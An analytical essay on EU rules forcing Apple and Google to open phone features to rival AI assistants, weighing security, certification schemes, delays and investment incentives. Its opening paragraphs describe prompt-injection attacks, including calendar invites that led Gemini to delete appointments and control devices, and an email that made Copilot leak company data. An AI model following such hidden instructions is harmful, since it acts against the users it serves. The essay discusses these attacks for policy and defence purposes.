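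Researchers have carried out such attacks on widely used assistants. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When the recipient asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini also read the hidden instructions, which led it to delete appointments, operate smart-home appliances and start a video call from the victim's phone. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. Google added defences after they reported the problem, and the researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to medium or lower.

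In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security reported a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A single email could make the assistant leak confidential company data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Defences help less against an attacker who studies them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never remove the weakness completely, and advised them to limit what a hijacked system can do.

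These are demonstrations, not counts of crimes, and assistants have changed since 2025. They are still enough to make the platform owners' concern reasonable.

### Whether a rival's assistant is riskier

The same demonstrations weaken the case for excluding rivals, because the attacks worked on Google's own assistant and Microsoft's. Siri AI uses models built on Gemini. Owning the operating system does not enable a model to distinguish a user's instructions from a stranger's.

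A platform owner may still have a better safety record than some rivals. It can fix the assistant and the operating system in one update, and it has the phone's reputation to protect. Apple also processes Siri's requests on the phone or on servers it designed for privacy, while a rival might store them for years. But these advantages belong to particular companies, and a careful rival could match them.

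The number of assistants has a clearer effect on risk. If each assistant with full access had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, a phone with three would have a 5.9% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.98³). A user who replaced Gemini with Claude would still have a 2% risk. Opening the system therefore raises the risk mainly for people who choose to give several assistants full access.

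Fraud is a better reason for caution. A criminal could publish a fake assistant that asks for permission to read messages, and the victim would grant it willingly. Google can reduce this risk by checking who developers are. It planned to require certified Android phones in some countries to install only apps from verified developers, starting in September 2026. According to public information, the plan left out the EU. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* describes the plan and says the Commission is considering Google's reasons for it. Identity checks would not stop a hijack, but they would keep out many fraudsters without giving Gemini an exclusive position.

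The Commission relies heavily on consent through permission screens. Consent protects a user who does not want a company to have her messages, but it does little to stop prompt injection from hijacking an assistant, because when she approves the assistant she cannot know what hostile text it will later read.

The operating system could protect the driver better by showing her the amount, the recipient and the delivery address before any payment or message, and waiting for her to tap. A hijacked assistant could not alter a screen that the operating system draws. Too many of these screens would train people to tap without reading, so the system would have to save them for actions that are hard to undo. Google could apply the same check to Gemini and its rivals without breaching the order's ban on extra friction for rivals.

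### Siri AI on European iPhones

Apple made the strongest form of the security defence on 8 June 2026, when it announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the DMA would require it to open the phone to any virtual assistant without essential protections. The Commission disputed almost every part of that account.

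| Point in dispute | Apple's account | The Commission's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the launch | Regulators accepted none of Apple's proposals | Apple chose not to launch, and nothing in the DMA stops it |
| What the DMA requires | Nearly unlimited access for any AI system, which could act without the user's continuing control | Access for others equivalent to Siri's, if the user consents |
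| The 18 months | A gradual rollout of safe access for rivals | An exemption that the law does not allow |
| Apple's technical plan | An intermediary that would give rivals the same features safely | No concrete proposal that would comply |

Apple calls the intermediary the Trusted System Agent. It would sit between a rival assistant and the phone, giving the assistant access to the same features as Siri AI. Apple has published few details, and the most important question is whether Siri AI would also go through the intermediary. If only rivals had to use it, it could make them slower or more restricted than Siri AI. If Siri AI used it too, one set of safeguards would cover every assistant, and the Commission would have less reason to object.

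Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right. The Commission's competition department refused *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, a request on the website AsktheEU for the Commission's correspondence with Apple and its papers on the Trusted System Agent.

The two accounts agree that under Apple's plan, Siri AI would have been on European iPhones for up to 18 months while rivals waited for full access. Counting from the September launch, the wait could have lasted until March 2028. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier objected that no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time, the Associated Press reported. He compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot excuse a driver from the speed limit.

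Apple can fairly point out that the Commission gave Google just over a year to open most of the Android features, and that Gemini keeps its exclusive functions on European phones in the meantime. The Commission can answer that Gemini was already on those phones, so a ban would have taken something away from users, whereas Apple wanted to add a new advantage. Google also has a binding timetable and has to report on its progress. These differences justify some caution about Apple's plan, but a supervised timetable for Siri AI would have been closer to the Commission's own practice than a flat refusal.

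Apple's release of Siri AI on Macs in the EU shows that it does not consider the assistant itself unsafe for Europeans. As Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe*, the DMA's access duty does not cover macOS or visionOS, the system for Apple's headset, so Apple can launch Siri AI there without sharing its functions. The Mac is also more open than the iPhone, since its user can let an app read the screen and control other programs.

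Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, testified in the 2021 Epic trial that the Mac, which is more open than the iPhone, had more malicious software than Apple found acceptable. The iPhone also has far more users, and it often holds their banking apps and the codes that protect their accounts. These are good reasons for stronger safeguards on the phone, but they do not explain why Siri should be the only assistant allowed through them.

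Part of the Commission's reply also undermines Apple's claim that regulators ignored the danger. The spokesman said Apple had been "unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met the EU's privacy and security standards (Euronews, 2026). On this account, the Commission wanted protections and thought Apple had not designed them.

The tone softened over the following months. Earlier in June, Federighi had accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively. On 30 June, Apple's Tim Cook spoke with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, and an EU spokesperson called the exchange "constructive", MacRumors (2026) reported. By mid-October, Apple stated in its small print that it was working constructively with the EU on a way forward, Schwuchow (2026) reported in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*.

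At the start of November, Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reports a journalist's impression from an Apple event that the prospects were better than the small print suggested. The article's guess is that Siri AI will arrive in spring 2027, which matches the best case Bloomberg's Mark Gurman gave in October. Neither forecast is an announcement by Apple.

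Observers also doubt Apple's motives. Van Genabith reports that Gurman sees the delay as a way to pressure the Commission. mobiFlip suspects that Apple had not finished Siri AI, since it lacked many languages, including German. But missing languages explain little of the delay. Apple planned to add French, Spanish and Portuguese in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, and iPhone owners in Ireland could have used Siri AI in English from the start.

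### Certified assistants on Android

Five weeks after Apple's announcement, the Commission adopted a compromise for Android. Google may restrict five of the 11 features to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity:

- the central index of app data;
- context-aware intelligence, such as Magic Cue's suggestions;
- App Functions;
- screen automation;
- control of the phone's settings.

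An assistant needs the first two to learn private details and the last three to act on them. The other six features, including the wake word and the live microphone stream, do not require certification, though the user still has to consent.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft terms for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts taking applications |
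| Within four weeks of an application | The certifier decides |
| 1 August 2027 | Latest date for Google to open the features |

A company that applies on the first day should therefore have an answer two months before the deadline. The European Commission says that independent certifiers will work alongside Google, that the criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and that Google may not add commercial requirements.

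Wolters Kluwer argues that the scheme nevertheless returns to Google much of the discretion the law was meant to remove. Google drafts the criteria, approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some of the criteria are also vague. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", such as prompt injection. Its developer must show that it keeps up with new vulnerabilities and has procedures for handling them.

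The security criteria have an obvious purpose, but the reasoning criterion has little to do with safety. A simple assistant that follows a short list of commands might be harder to hijack than a sophisticated one and still fail that criterion. The order has a separate process for services that do not use AI, which may help some simple assistants.

Frequent updates could cause more trouble than the first application. If every new model needed its own assessment, a company that changed its model four times a year could spend up to 16 weeks a year waiting, while Google could update Gemini at any time. Google could avoid this unfairness by submitting Gemini to the same process.

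Google may also suspend a certified assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer compares this with Google's Play Protect, which can disable Android apps remotely and has flagged harmless ones. The power to suspend quickly is hard to do without, because a hijack could spread through a popular assistant in hours, but its fairness depends on how quickly an innocent company can regain access. Two weeks without screen automation could be long enough for many users to get used to ordering with Gemini.

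The Android criteria are hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, because they consider a developer's reputability, while that decision ruled out restrictions based on distrust of other companies. A Wolters Kluwer commentary suggests that the Commission may regard AI agents as riskier than the watches and headphones in Apple's case. The other explanation it offers, which it finds less likely, is that the Commission may believe Google can screen its rivals without adding obstacles.

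Assistants pose a greater risk than headsets, which is a sound reason for treating the two differently. A badly made headset might leak some notifications, while a hijacked assistant could read a person's messages and spend their money. But the same reasoning should apply to the iPhone. If Apple could certify assistants on similar terms, it would no longer have to admit "any virtual assistant", the requirement it complained about most in June. The Commission has not issued such a scheme for iOS, and Apple would have to accept checks on its decisions in return.

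Common tests would reduce Google's discretion. Testers could give every assistant the same 1,000 hostile messages. If the limit was 25 obeyed messages, a rival that obeyed 22 would pass even if Gemini obeyed only 20. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed test would soon make assistants look safer than they are, since attackers adapt, so the certifiers would have to keep changing it. Outside certifiers could run the tests with less suspicion than Google would face, provided Google did not choose only certifiers it liked.

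### Features that Europeans go without

Besides weakening security, forced access may lead a platform owner to keep a new feature from users rather than share it with rivals. Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that the Siri AI dispute involves the second such delay for Apple's AI features there. The first set reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch.

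The Siri AI delay affects more than the iPhone. Siri AI on an Apple Watch needs a paired iPhone that has it, so EU owners of the watch cannot use it either. Developers in the EU cannot test the new Siri features in their iPhone apps. Schwuchow reports that Apple is also not selling HomeView, its new tablet with a speaker, in the EU.

The Commission replies that the DMA forbids none of these products, and that Apple has to find a lawful way to sell them. That makes withholding them Apple's decision, but users still go without them. A rule that makes sharing a condition of launch gives a company a reason to wait until sharing is ready, and sometimes to use the delay as a bargaining tool.

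Apple seems to have withheld more of Siri AI from the EU than the duty to share can explain. The new Siri includes an app for returning to past conversations, a feature that ChatGPT already offers in an ordinary downloadable app. mobiFlip argues that Apple could have launched Siri AI in the EU without some extras. Apple may not have wanted to build a reduced version for one region, but withholding everything also increased the pressure on the Commission.

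A delay can be worth accepting if the access that follows lasts. Suppose Siri AI is worth €3 a month to each European iPhone owner and arrives nine months late, a loss of €27. If equal access for rivals is worth €1 a month to them, the gain makes up for the delay after 27 months. If Apple also withheld every later upgrade for nine months, the gain might never make up for the losses. The outcome therefore depends on whether the current dispute produces a method that can be reused for later features.

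### Who would pay for the next feature

Platform owners also argue that they will invest less if they have to give away what they build. Because the Android order requires Google to share new functions at once and for free, Gemini gets no head start from the engineering work that Google pays for.

Suppose a new version of screen automation costs Google $100 million to build. It would bring in $60 million by making Android more attractive, and another $70 million if only Gemini could use it.

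| | Gemini alone can use it | Every assistant can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Income from a better Android | $60 million | $60 million |
| Extra income for Gemini | $70 million | $0 |
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Result | $30 million profit | $40 million loss |

In this example, Google would not build the feature if it had to share it. If the improvement to Android by itself brought in $120 million, Google would build the feature either way. Apple is more likely to be in that position with the iPhone, because it sells the phone and can raise the price. On a Galaxy, Samsung collects much of the extra income.

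The Commission expects the duty to increase innovation overall, since other developers can build on the opened functions and the gatekeeper has to improve its own products to stay ahead. Both effects are plausible. An AI company has little reason to develop an agent that can operate apps if Android blocks it, and Google has less reason to improve Gemini if no rival can do the same tasks. But neither effect helps if Google stops improving the underlying function.

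Regulators could restore some of Google's incentive by allowing a reasonable access fee, as the Court of Justice did in the Android Auto case under competition law. They could also allow a short head start before sharing begins. But a fee can exclude rivals, as Meta's fee on WhatsApp did in the Commission's view, and a head start could be risky because Scott Morton fears that AI services could tip quickly toward one provider. Apple's 18-month plan was in effect a request for a long head start on a very large set of functions. A few months for a single function would do rivals much less harm.

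### Regulators' engineers and phone makers' costs

Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Commission has the staff to supervise the Android order. The Commission has to judge whether rival assistants work as well as Gemini on many kinds of phone, and now also whether Google's certification decisions are fair. It had six months to finish the proceedings, and Google's engineers know Android far better than any regulator can.

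The Commission answers that it does not work alone. It held technical meetings with Google and other companies, and for the Apple decisions it consulted security experts inside and outside its own staff. It also left the technical design to Google, which keeps regulators from making bad engineering decisions. But its shortage of expertise becomes a problem again when it has to prove that a company failed to comply.

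Phone makers have less reason to worry about direct costs, because the order doesn't require them to add hardware or do the engineering work assigned to Google. They still face some indirect costs. A maker that alters Android will need to do more testing before each update to make sure rival assistants still work. Cheap phones with little memory may struggle to keep several assistants running, and memory chips are currently expensive.

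Forced access could also leave phone makers with less to sell to AI companies. Samsung could offer Perplexity a wake word because it controls the low-power chip in its phones. Once every assistant can use that chip through Android, AI companies will have less reason to bargain with Samsung for access. Samsung can still sell the default position, and its phones may attract buyers who want a wider choice of assistants.

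### Lighter remedies

Regulators could take several measures that would restrict platform owners less than requiring full access, and most would add less security risk.

| Remedy | What changes for a rival | What the rival still lacks | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice screen | Users see it when they choose an assistant | Any function reserved for the owner's assistant | Almost none |
| Ban on exclusive deals | Phone makers may install it | The same reserved functions | Almost none |
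| Confirmed actions through App Functions | It can request actions that an app's developer has approved | Apps whose developers have approved none | Moderate |
| Certified full access | It can do what the owner's assistant does | A guarantee that certification is fair | Higher |

Choice screens have barely changed market shares in search, though they might do more for ChatGPT, which people already know. Judge Mehta's order against exclusive deals lets Samsung install rivals beside Gemini. Neither remedy lets a rival operate the delivery app, so neither helps it place the driver's food order. The remedies are good enough if most people use assistants to ask questions.

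A compromise would open App Functions first and screen automation later. With App Functions, a delivery company could offer "repeat an order" but not "change the delivery address", so a hijacked assistant would have little to abuse. The app could also ask the user to confirm the payment. Screen automation can reach almost anything a person could tap, so it needs stronger tests. The Commission instead put both on the same timetable and required certification for both.

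The weakness of the gradual approach is that developers may not publish enough actions. A delivery company might support Gemini, which comes with many Android phones, but not smaller assistants. Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring that any action open to the platform owner's assistant also be open to certified rivals. Rivals would still need screen automation for apps that publish no actions, and a long delay in allowing it would leave Gemini as the only assistant able to use those apps.
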